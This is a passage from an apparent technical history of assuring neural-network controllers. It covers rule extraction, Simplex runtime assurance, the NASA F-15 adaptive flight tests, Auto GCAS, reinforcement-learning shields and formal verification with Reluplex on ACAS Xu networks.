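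This kind of extraction assumes that every unit is almost fully on or almost fully off, because a unit that is half on passes along only half of its weight and the sums above no longer work. It also assumes that training leaves the meaning of each unit roughly unchanged, because the extracted rules reuse the original names. Towell and Shavlik examined their trained networks and found that both assumptions generally held.

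They also described how the names could become misleading. If the original rules lack a term that the task requires, training may change the meaning of an existing unit to supply it. In the car, for example, a unit called "the road is icy" might come to respond to darkness as well. An extracted rule such as "if the road is icy, slow down" would still look sensible, and its wording would not reveal the change. Recent neuro-symbolic programs have the same problem.

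### Results on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested their method on two problems in molecular biology. The first problem was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a protein attaches to start the reading of a gene. They had 53 promoters, 53 other sequences, and a set of rules from the biological literature. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out when it makes a protein. For this they had 1,000 examples and 21 rules from textbooks.

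The initial rules classified 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples correctly, but these figures overstate how good the rules were. The promoter rules required such exact matches that they rejected all 106 sequences, which was correct for half of them only because half were not promoters. The splice-junction rules recognised 40% of one kind of boundary and 3% of the other.

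The rules extracted from the trained networks were about as accurate as the networks themselves on sequences not used in training. On promoters, they were significantly more accurate than the rules from three purely symbolic learning programs. On splice junctions, though, a standard program that learned a decision tree from the examples, without a network or initial rules, did about as well.

In the 1993 paper, Towell and Shavlik replaced a promoter network of about 3,000 links with nine rules. Several of the rules still contained numerical weights, and Towell and Shavlik called them "somewhat murky", but they were readable enough to be informative. The original rules had required a match at every position, while the new ones accepted partial matches. The network had also learned to ignore a group of rules about the twist of the DNA molecule. A purely symbolic program dropped the same rules,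 and another seldom used them, so Towell and Shavlik concluded that this part of the biological theory mattered less than its supporters had suggested.

This was a success for rule extraction. Towell and Shavlik cautioned that it might not generalise widely, because DNA problems may suit N-of-M rules unusually well. A protein can attach to a promoter if enough of several possible bonds form, no matter which ones. The method also needed a network that had initially been built from rules.

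### Why exact extraction is impractical

In principle, a program could extract rules that match a network perfectly. Towell and Shavlik called the simplest approach SUBSET. For each unit, it searches for every combination of inputs certain to push the total over the threshold and writes each one down as a rule. For the unit with seven inputs, it would find three rules: A and C, A and F, and C and F.

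The number of rules grows very quickly. Suppose a unit has thirty equally weighted inputs and switches on when any fifteen are true. Each set of fifteen needs its own rule, and there are 155,117,520 such sets. A single N-of-M rule can replace them all because the weights are equal, but there may be no such compact rule when every weight is different.

Practical versions of SUBSET therefore stop searching early. One group in 1988 allowed at most four conditions per rule and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik limited their own version to about 300 rules for each DNA problem. Those rules were significantly less accurate than the networks.

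A cleverer search cannot remove the difficulty in general, partly because a small network can represent any logical formula, as KBANN's first step shows. If the formula can never be true, the network never switches on, so an exact set of rules for it is empty. A fast method of exact extraction would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether any given formula can be true. This is the satisfiability problem, and nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case. The computer scientist Mostefa Golea showed in 1996 that finding the shortest set of if-then rules equivalent to a trained network is also hard in the worst case. Particular networks may be much easier, but a user cannot count on having one of them.

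### Trees that approximate the network

Approximate rules may still be useful when exact ones are out of reach. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, a program that feeds inputs to a network, records the answers, and builds a decision tree that gives similar answers. It does not use the network's weights. A decision tree is a series of tests, such as "is the obstacle nearer than 20 metres?", in which each answer leads to another test or to a final decision.

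Programs that learn trees from a fixed set of examples run short of examples further down the tree, because each test divides them. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that would reach the relevant part of the tree and running the network on them. Since it needs only the network's outputs, it works on networks that nobody built from rules, and Craven and Shavlik reported that it scaled well to large ones. They found that the trees were comprehensible and accurate and had "a high level of fidelity" to the networks.

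Even when a tree has high fidelity to a network, a property proved for the tree may not hold for the network. Suppose a tree agrees with a braking network in 97% of 10,000 recorded situations, and an engineer proves that the tree always brakes for a pedestrian. The tree and the network disagree in 300 recordings, so if only 100 recordings contain a pedestrian, the network could fail to brake in all of them. The two might disagree more often in situations unlike the recordings.

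Measured disagreements between extracted rules and their networks tend to cluster where the network is wrong. Towell and Shavlik's extracted rules gave the same answer as the network for 93% of the splice-junction examples and 99% of the promoter examples used in training. When the network was wrong, agreement fell to 31% and 10%. The networks made few mistakes on these examples, so the overall figures stayed high. Rules that avoid a network's mistakes are good for classifying DNA but much less useful to a safety engineer, who would be reading them to find out where the network goes wrong.

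### Rules with proofs

In the mid-1990s the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun developed validity interval analysis to obtain rules that were certain to agree with a network on some inputs, instead of rules that approximately agreed with it on all of them. The method checks a proposed rule by trying to prove that the network obeys it. It assumes that the rule is broken and assigns each unit a range of possible values. It then works forwards and backwards through the network, narrowing each range to the values consistent with the others. If a range becomes empty, no input can break the rule.

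The small braking network from the beginning, b = max(0, 0.5v − 0.25d + 2), shows how this works. The proposed rule is that if the speed v is between 10 and 20 metres per second and the distance d is at most 20 metres, then the braking command b is at least 2.

1. Assume that some input meets both conditions but that b is less than 2.
2. Then 0.5v − 0.25d + 2 must also be less than 2, so 0.5v is less than 0.25d.
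3. Since d is at most 20, 0.25d is at most 5, so v is less than 10.
4. But v is at least 10. No value is left for v, and the rule is proved.

The result is a guarantee about the network itself, so there is no need to measure fidelity. To find longer rules, a program can start with a small range of inputs around one example and widen it for as long as the proof succeeds.

The method is sound but incomplete. It keeps a separate range for each unit, so it can miss how units depend on each other, as in the earlier example of x − x. In a larger network these errors accumulate across layers, and the method may fail to prove rules that are true of the network. A proved rule also covers only the ranges in its conditions, so a readable set of such rules could leave most inputs unexplained. Modern tools for verifying networks still calculate bounds of this kind, with refinements that tighten them.

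### What a safety case would need

By the early 2000s engineers were using neural networks in medicine, industry and defence, but in safety-critical systems they generally limited the networks to giving advice. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), Kurd and Kelly of the University of York argued that this limit existed because nobody had produced a convincing safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British defence standards required a safety case for safety-related software and expected it to draw on analysis as well as testing. Kurd and Kelly complained that research had concentrated on improving networks' average performance, which does not show that anyone has found and controlled the hazards.

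They proposed four criteria:

- The network computes the intended function, or a safe part of it.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, and further learning does not spoil what was right before.
- It tolerates faulty inputs, either by detecting and suppressing them or by remaining in a safe state.
- It never produces a hazardous output, whatever the input.

Kurd and Kelly suggested rule extraction as one way to meet the first criterion, and thought methods that analyse individual units and weights could contribute to the argument. A method that only compares inputs with outputs could not provide a satisfactory argument, because the network remains a black box. By that standard a TREPAN tree would not be enough on its own, however high its fidelity. For the last criterion they suggested a monitor or fixed limits on the output.

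The criteria were stricter than the earlier promise that explanations would justify confidence. They were also more useful, because an engineer could try to demonstrate that a network met each one. Kurd and Kelly did not show that any network did. They expected that meeting the criteria would require restricting networks, for example by allowing learning during development but not in use, and they warned that too many restrictions could remove the advantages of using a network. The first criterion also faces the earlier problem that nobody can specify exactly what a pedestrian detector should do.

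### Fidelity in recent research

Interest in extraction revived with deep learning, whose networks are far larger than those of the 1990s. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, covers 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that used symbolic methods to explain or constrain deep networks. Of these, 79 extracted rules, trees or other symbolic descriptions from trained networks. The number of extraction studies has levelled off, with 37 from 2020 to 2022 and 35 from 2023 to mid-2025. Over the same two periods, the number of studies that inserted symbolic knowledge during training rose from 18 to 42.

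The review found that short sets of rules still miss unusual cases and long ones still become unreadable. Compact rules and trees often reach high fidelity on tabular data, but on images they tend to grow too large or explain only a small region of inputs. Extracted rules can also become outdated when the data or the network changes, so Stan and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction regularly. They also recommend measuring fidelity separately for different groups of cases. That would catch some of the failures that an average of 97% can hide, provided that someone defines the right groups.

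Even perfectly faithful rules may not help people as much as Towell and Shavlik hoped. Stan and colleagues describe experiments with 3,800 participants in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Readable models may still be useful to experts with time to study them, but the experiments are evidence against assuming that people will catch a model's errors because they can read it. The review found few studies that tested symbolic explanations on people.

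### Replacing the network with the tree

A simple answer to the problem of fidelity is to use the extracted rules and discard the network. Towell and Shavlik had already pointed out that fidelity matters when people want to understand a network or transfer its knowledge. If the rules make the decisions, they can be judged by how good those decisions are. The network is then used only to produce the rules, and its mistakes matter only if the rules repeat them.

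Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama took this approach in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They used networks that had learned by trial and error to control a system to train decision trees for the same job. Copying a controller is harder than copying a classifier because a controller's decisions affect what it encounters next. A tree trained only on the network's own runs may make a small mistake, reach a situation the network never encountered, and then make a larger mistake.

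Their program, VIPER, deals with this by repeatedly running the current tree, recording the situations it gets into, looking up what the network would have done in each, and training a new tree on all the data collected so far. It also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm. This is more useful than aiming for the highest possible fidelity, because the tree can safely differ from the network when two actions are almost equally good, but not when one of them loses the game.

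Bastani and colleagues then proved that one tree would never lose at a simplified version of Pong, a video game in which a paddle has to return a ball. They also proved that a second tree would keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, and that a third, for a variant of the Atari version of Pong, was robust to small changes in its input. Each tree performed as well as the network it came from. Decision trees suit this kind of proof because each divides the possible situations into a limited number of regions, with a simple decision in each, and a solver can work through them.

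The tree covered by the proof is also the controller that runs, so differences between the extracted rules and the network no longer matter. The guarantee still depends on other conditions. The proof for the simplified game relies on an exact description of how the ball and paddle move, which exists because people wrote the game. For a real car, engineers would have to assume a description of the road and of other drivers.

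The replacement also has to be able to do the network's job. All three trees received a few meaningful numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, and even the Atari tree did not use the pixels on the screen. A tree that controlled a car would need to receive the distance to the nearest pedestrian as a number. A neural network would probably have to calculate that distance from camera images, and the proof about the tree would not cover that network's mistakes.

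## Conventional safeguards around learned controllers, 1990s to 2026

Many engineers kept the neural network without explaining it and surrounded it with conventional software simple enough to verify, rather than replacing it with a readable decision tree.

### A verified backup

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University created the best-known design of this kind so that factories and armed forces could upgrade software while it was running. It initially had nothing to do with neural networks. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described a plant that never adopted a proven improvement because the last change to its control code had shut down the whole process. The standard safeguard was to run the same program on several computers and take a majority vote, but this did not help with upgrades.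 If engineers upgraded one computer out of three, the other two outvoted it, and if they upgraded two, any bug in the new version won the vote.

Sha and colleagues' Simplex architecture lets an untrusted program control a system for as long as a trusted one could still take over. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an upside-down pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software. They could insert any bug, and the researchers reported that the changes could improve the control but not worsen it.

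In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They run the fast program first, allowing it only to rearrange the items, and check the order of the result in a single pass through the list. If the fast program is late or its answer is out of order, the slow program sorts the list, so the final answer is correct however bad the fast program is.

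Controlling a machine is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether a backup controller could still recover the system after the command. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified baseline controller serves as the backup. The switching logic hands control to the baseline controller whenever the system is about to leave the recoverable region, the states from which the baseline controller can keep it safe.

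For a car, the baseline controller could simply brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the obstacle ahead is not moving, stopping from speed v takes v²/16 metres, so the recoverable region is every combination of speed v and distance d where

d ≥ v² / 16

At 20 metres per second the car needs 25 metres. Suppose that the switching logic checks every tenth of a second, and that the network's command is to hold that speed:

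```
obstacle at 28 metres:  26 metres left after 0.1 s   (allow)
obstacle at 26 metres:  24 metres left after 0.1 s   (brake now)
```

The car can still stop when it is 26 metres from an obstacle, but a tenth of a second later it could not, so the backup has to act before anything has gone wrong. This also corrects the earlier rule that ignored any obstacle more than 20 metres away. At 40 metres per second, the backup would take over at about 100 metres.

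The proof starts with the car inside the recoverable region. In each tenth of a second, either the network's command keeps it there or the baseline controller takes over and keeps it there. The car therefore never hits the obstacle, whatever the network does.

Since the proof does not depend on the network's weights, it remains valid after retraining. Engineers can therefore change the primary controller without repeating the verification, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues count among the main benefits of the approach in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

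The proof depends on the brakes and the distance reading. If a wet road halves the braking to 4 metres per second squared, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 50 metres, so a car that starts braking at 25 metres will crash. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha acknowledge that physical damage can similarly change how a system responds so much that the original backup no longer works.

Engineers could always assume wet brakes, but then the car would have to keep twice the distance on dry roads. The approach is usually overcautious in this way. Maderbacher and colleagues explain that verification tools tend to underestimate the recoverable region, so the backup takes over more often than necessary and performance suffers. Their method rechecks each takeover. If it can prove that the backup would also have been safe from the state the advanced controller was heading for, it adds that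 state to the region and does not interfere there again. They also point out that many earlier papers assumed a verified backup and a correct switching rule, although providing these is much of the work.

Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, where neither the normal flight controller nor the secondary one is a neural network. The normal controller is complex, while the secondary one uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

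### A learning network in an F-15

In 2006 NASA tested a heavily modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that continued to learn during flight. A conventional controller worked out how to move the control surfaces, and three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to its commands. When the aircraft did not move as intended, a learning rule adjusted the networks' weights to reduce the error. NASA hoped this would help pilots control a damaged aircraft.

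The networks ran on a single processor with no duplicate, so the engineers planned for a fault that would push a control surface rapidly to one side and hold it there. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe monitors in the flight computers that could disconnect the networks and return to conventional control. The original monitor disconnected them when a measurement such as acceleration passed a fixed limit. In a simulated pitch-up fault, it did so at 6 g (six times the force of gravity), but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll fault, the engineers considered the response unacceptable, but the monitor never acted because the sideways acceleration stayed under the limit.

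The mistake was checking whether the aircraft had reached a forbidden state instead of whether it could still avoid one. The engineers added a monitor, the floating limiter, which placed a slowly moving window around each of the networks' commands. A command could change quickly within its window, but if it kept moving in one direction, it reached the edge. The limiter then held the command back and paused the learning. If the command kept pushing against the edge for more than a fraction of a second, the limiter disconnected the networks. With this limiter, the acceleration in the simulated faults peaked at about 2.3 g.

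NASA tested the limiter by inserting faults at half-second intervals throughout simulated manoeuvres, but did not prove that it would always work. The engineers generally did not fly a test if any simulated fault loaded the airframe beyond 80% of its design limit. In simulations of the most severe damage, the limiter was sometimes too cautious and disconnected the networks almost as soon as they were switched on.

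*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes flights in which engineers simulated damage by freezing one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. Moving the stick forwards or backwards then made the aircraft roll more than pitch. Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 to 10, where anything below 4 is good.

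Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement overall. The networks generally improved the pitch response, and one pilot said the damaged aircraft felt more like the undamaged one. But the other pilot ran into a rolling oscillation in two of three tests and rated the roll control 7 in both, compared with 4 and 3 for the same task without the networks. The pilots had also learned to compensate for the frozen surface themselves, which left the networks less to improve.

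Because the networks had so few weights, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes could trace the oscillation to a single weight, which fed the aircraft's roll into the pitch correction. A larger value for another weight would have cancelled the effect, but that weight did not adjust because the engineers had set the learning rule to ignore errors as small as those from the oscillation.

The control system also had a mathematical proof that its tracking errors and the networks' weights would stay within bounds. But the proof did not cover handling, and a bounded error can still make an aircraft hard to fly. The engineers had designed the limiter to prevent violent movements rather than awkward ones.

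### Avoiding the ground

The untrusted controller can also be a person. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery, which must be safe however often they press the button. The clearest success of this approach, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), also backs up a human pilot rather than a neural network. It takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground.

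In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft repeatedly ordered the student to recover. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

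From 1992 to 2004, 24 people died in 34 accidents in which a US Air Force F-16 flew into the ground while under control, according to an Air Force article republished by DefenceTalk. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both pages are undated, and both organisations helped develop the system. Each save depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, though that is hard to doubt in the case of the unconscious student. The Air Force added the system to the F-35 in 2019, and Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that F-16s were still using it that May.

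Ground collision avoidance suits a runtime monitor unusually well because the requirement is simple, the recovery is a standard manoeuvre, and the terrain does not move. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* explains that Auto GCAS uses GPS and a digital terrain database, so it does not have to recognise the ground in camera images. Fighter pilots often have good reasons to fly low, so Air Combat Command also required the system to activate only when necessary. Auto GCAS covers only collisions with the ground, and the Air Force needed a separate system for collisions between aircraft.

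Aviation now has a standard for such designs. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets requirements for the safety monitor, the switch, the recovery function and the component that manages their inputs. It is aimed mainly at drones, and its worked examples include ground collision avoidance, a machine-learning autopilot and a neural flight controller. These protective parts must meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment, but the complex function they guard need not. A manufacturer could therefore use a network that nobody could certify by conventional means, and update it later with little new paperwork. The 2021 edition still appears in ASTM's contents list for 2026.

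Engineers derive requirements for their own aircraft from the standard and then have to verify and validate those requirements, so following the standard does not amount to a proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor should increase confidence in a system, not replace all confidence in the primary controller.

### Computing a shield

NASA's engineers designed their limiter by hand and tuned it in a simulator, whereas a tool constructs a shield automatically. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Without a shield, the agent may have to cause accidents to learn to avoid them, so the researchers wanted protection during training as well as afterwards.

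They write the specification in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. G means "always" and X means "at the next step". A warehouse robot that must not collide with a forklift could have the specification

G(the robot and the forklift are in different cells)

The tool also needs a simplified model of how the environment can behave. From the model and the specification it builds a game in which the environment tries to cause a violation and the robot tries to prevent one. Suppose the warehouse has a corridor of five cells and a side room, R, that opens off cell 2 and is too small for the forklift:

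```
1  2  3  4  5
   R
```

In each turn, the forklift moves first and then the robot. Each can move one cell or stay where it is. The tool starts with every arrangement in which they are in different cells. It then removes any arrangement from which the forklift can hit the robot, or can make a move after which every choice for the robot leads to a crash or to an arrangement already removed. It repeats this until no more arrangements need to be removed.

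Cell 1 is a dead end, so consider a robot standing there:

1. If the forklift is in cell 2, it can hit the robot at once. The tool removes this arrangement, and for the same reason it removes the one with the robot in cell 2 and the forklift in cell 3.
2. If the forklift is in cell 3, it can move to cell 2. The robot can only stay in cell 1, which gives an arrangement from step 1, so this one goes too.
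3. If the forklift is in cell 4, it can move to cell 3. The robot can stay in cell 1 or move to cell 2, but the earlier steps have ruled out both, so this one also goes.
4. If the forklift is in cell 5, the robot has time to reach cell 2 and then the side room. This arrangement stays.

The shield therefore lets the robot enter cell 1 only when the forklift is in cell 5. If the forklift were in cell 4, two empty cells would still separate them, but the robot might not be able to escape. The arrangements that remain at the end of the game analysis correspond to Simplex's recoverable region.

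Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Whenever a valve opens or closes, it must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. Up to 6 litres can flow in during that time while nothing flows out, so the shield does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. The tool calculated this limit, which was not in the specification, from a game with 602 states in less than a second.

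A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice if that choice is unsafe. Replacement works even with a network that will not be retrained. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields enforce the specification and block an action only if it could lead to a violation in the model of the environment. The proof does not depend on how the agent works, and developers now apply similar checks to language-model agents. The shield has to stay on after training, because an agent whose mistakes never have consequences may not learn to avoid them.

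In one experiment, a simulated car had to learn to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also learned faster in the water tank and tended to do so on small grids with walls and a moving opponent. In Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and scores stayed about the same. The shields therefore hurt performance little or not at all, but the tasks were simple and the tool could compute each shield in about two seconds or less.

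The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. If the forklift moved two cells in one turn, the game would count that as a win for the robot, since a loss would not be the robot's fault. From then on, the proof would no longer guarantee safety. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, and consider it unavoidable whenever the safety of an action depends on the situation.

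### Shields under uncertainty

A shield that guards against everything the environment might do can be too restrictive to use. Any pedestrian on the pavement might step into the road, so a car with such a shield might hardly be able to move in a city. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the chance of a violation within some number of steps stays below a limit. This makes the car usable, but the risk accumulates over many decisions. With a limit of one in a million per decision and ten decisions a second, a car makes 3.6 million decisions in 100 hours, which could permit an average of 3.6 violations.

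Marra and colleagues note that looking further ahead can also greatly increase the computation required. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) spreads this work out by computing the shield while the system runs. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) handles environments whose inner workings are unknown, but it still obtains its shield by solving a game against a model, so the model's accuracy limits the protection.

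The system often cannot observe everything that affects safety. Suppose the warehouse robot's sensors show only that the forklift is in either cell 4 or cell 5. Entering cell 1 would be safe in one case but not the other, so a shield that guarantees safety has to block it. When the sensors provide less information, the shield has to block more actions.

### A detector that misses pedestrians

A shield can allow for uncertainty that its designers know about, but not for a wrong sensor reading reported with high confidence. Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments avoided this problem. In Seaquest, the network played from screen images, while the shield took the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. A car on a real street has no simulator to supply such data, so its shield probably has to rely on another neural network to locate pedestrians.

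Suppose the shield always stops the car in time for any pedestrian the detector reports, but the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. In 10,000 encounters, the shield would give about 10 pedestrians no protection. The proof that the shield is correct would still hold, because it covers only the pedestrians the detector reports.

What happens to those 10 depends on the network that drives the car. Suppose that without a shield it would fail to brake for 1 pedestrian in 100:

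```
no shield:                                  100 failures in 10,000
shield that shares the network's detector:   10 failures in 10,000
shield with an independent detector:        0.1 failures in 10,000
```

If the network and the shield share a detector, neither reacts to the 10 pedestrians it misses, but the shield prevents the other 90 failures. If the shield has its own detector and the two make mistakes independently, a failure requires both to go wrong at once, which happens on average once in 100,000 encounters. Darkness or heavy rain could affect both detectors, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, and the true figure would probably lie in between.

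Even the worst of these shields removes nine-tenths of the failures. Whichever network is installed, the shield eliminates every case in which the detector reports a pedestrian and the network drives on anyway. That is a good reason to use one, but a shielded system is still far from the standard of commercial aviation, where, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, "extremely improbable" means about one failure in a billion flight hours. To get closer, engineers can add a different kind of sensor, such as radar, or try to prove properties of the detecting network itself.

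## Proving properties of trained networks, 2010 to 2026

A proof about a trained network shows that its output satisfies a condition for every input in a region. A verification tool searches for a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

Researchers choose regions of inputs that they can define exactly. If the inputs are a few meaningful numbers, such as speed and distance, the region can be a range for each. For images, the region is usually every image whose pixel values all lie within a small amount ε of a given picture's. A network that gives all these images the same label is locally robust at that picture.

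*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) the seminal contribution to this field. The units in Pulina and Tacchella's networks computed a smooth S-shaped curve, which is hard to reason about exactly. They replaced each curve with a simpler approximation, chosen so that if the simplified network was safe, the original was too. When the solver found a counterexample that worked only on the simplified network, the program refined the approximation and tried again. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), this method could handle networks with at most 20 hidden units, the units between the input and the output.

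### Splitting a network into cases

Much of the later work concerns networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs to get a total t, then outputs ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The braking formula is a single ReLU.

A ReLU that is on passes its total unchanged, and one that is off outputs 0. Once a tool has fixed which units are on, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which standard methods solve quickly. But 20 units have about a million possible on-off combinations, and 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

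A network with two ReLUs is enough to show why the cases matter. Suppose a car has two distance sensors, whose readings x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, and a small network measures how far they disagree:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method calculates a range for each unit separately, as validity interval analysis did. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is too weak to prove the property, because the separate ranges don't reflect that x1 cannot be both larger and smaller than x2. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this type "can make stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

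Splitting on which input is larger solves the problem:

1. If x1 is at least x2, then h2 is 0, so y = h1, which is at most 1.
2. If x1 is less than x2, then h1 is 0, so y = h2, which is at most 1.

In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property. With interval bounds alone, the proof works only after the split. Two units could have required four cases, but two were enough here because one split determined the state of both units.

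### Why some networks will always be hard

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But the proof turns a logical formula into a network, so a method that always found a counterexample quickly when one exists would also solve the satisfiability problem quickly. That problem is the obstacle to exact rule extraction.

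The formula is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Each letter becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For this condition, the network computes

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

The sum in the inner brackets counts how many of the three parts are true. If at least one is true, the ReLU outputs 0 and c is 1; otherwise, c is 0. The network then adds up the values of c for all n conditions, and the total reaches n only if every condition holds.

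The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, which represent neither true nor false. One more ReLU per input can exclude them. For an input A from 0 to 1, the network can output A − ReLU(2A − 1), which is 0 only when A is 0 or 1, and the specification can require that output to be 0. (Katz and colleagues used a slightly different construction.) A tool that proves the total never reaches n under these conditions has proved that no assignment of truth values satisfies the formula.

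As with rule extraction, this result concerns the worst case, and networks that people train for practical jobs may be much easier.

### How Reluplex puts off splitting

Katz and colleagues built their tool, Reluplex, on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex starts from values that may violate some constraints and corrects the violations one at a time. Reluplex treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, whose values may temporarily not satisfy the ReLU function, and corrects these violations in the same way.

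Suppose the engineer asks whether the sensor network's output can reach 0.5:

1. Every value starts at 0. Since y has to be at least 0.5, Reluplex raises y to 0.5, and raises h1 to 0.5 so that y = h1 + h2 still holds.
2. Now h1 is 0.5 but x1 − x2 is 0, so the first ReLU is broken. Reluplex repairs it by raising x1 to 0.5.
3. This makes x2 − x1 equal to −0.5, for which h2 = 0 is correct. Every constraint now holds.

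The readings 0.5 and 0 are therefore an answer, and Reluplex found it without splitting any unit into cases. It splits a unit only after repairing it repeatedly, and Katz and colleagues set the limit at five because that worked well in their experiments.

When Reluplex does split on a unit, it recalculates the ranges of the other variables. This often settles more units, as it did for the two sensors. In Katz and colleagues' main tests, splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

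Reluplex was tested against five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours per question. It answered all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds. The best of the other solvers answered three.

### Collision avoidance for drones

The main tests used networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which might be too large for certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network handled one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

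A network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the one with the lowest score is chosen. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, some for a single network and others for nearly all of them. These five give an idea of the results:

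| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, never advise "clear" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
| If another aircraft is distant and much slower, keep the score for "clear" below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 | 110 hours |
| If another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, advise "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
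| If vertical separation is large, never advise a strong turn | Undecided for the one network tested | Timed out |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", repeat it or advise "clear" | Counterexample for the one network tested | 11 hours |

The counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

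Another property required that "clear" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks tested, which later led the researchers to decide that the property was wrong and the behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn even when the other aircraft is far away.

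Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. The proofs improved on this because they covered every input in their regions.

However, the regions could be narrow. The first property in the table applies when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and flying almost straight at each other, at 980 and 960 feet per second or more. If they were at the same altitude, they would meet in less than a second. The proof is useful because it shows that no network would advise "clear" at that point, but it does not show that an earlier warning would come in time.

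Larger regions also take much longer to check. At one input, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 would not alter the advice, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so Katz and colleagues could not fully guarantee that its proofs were sound.

### Straight lines and branch and bound

Many of the best tools since then rely on linear bound propagation. They enclose each ReLU between two straight lines instead of giving it a fixed range, so the bounds preserve some of the dependencies between units.

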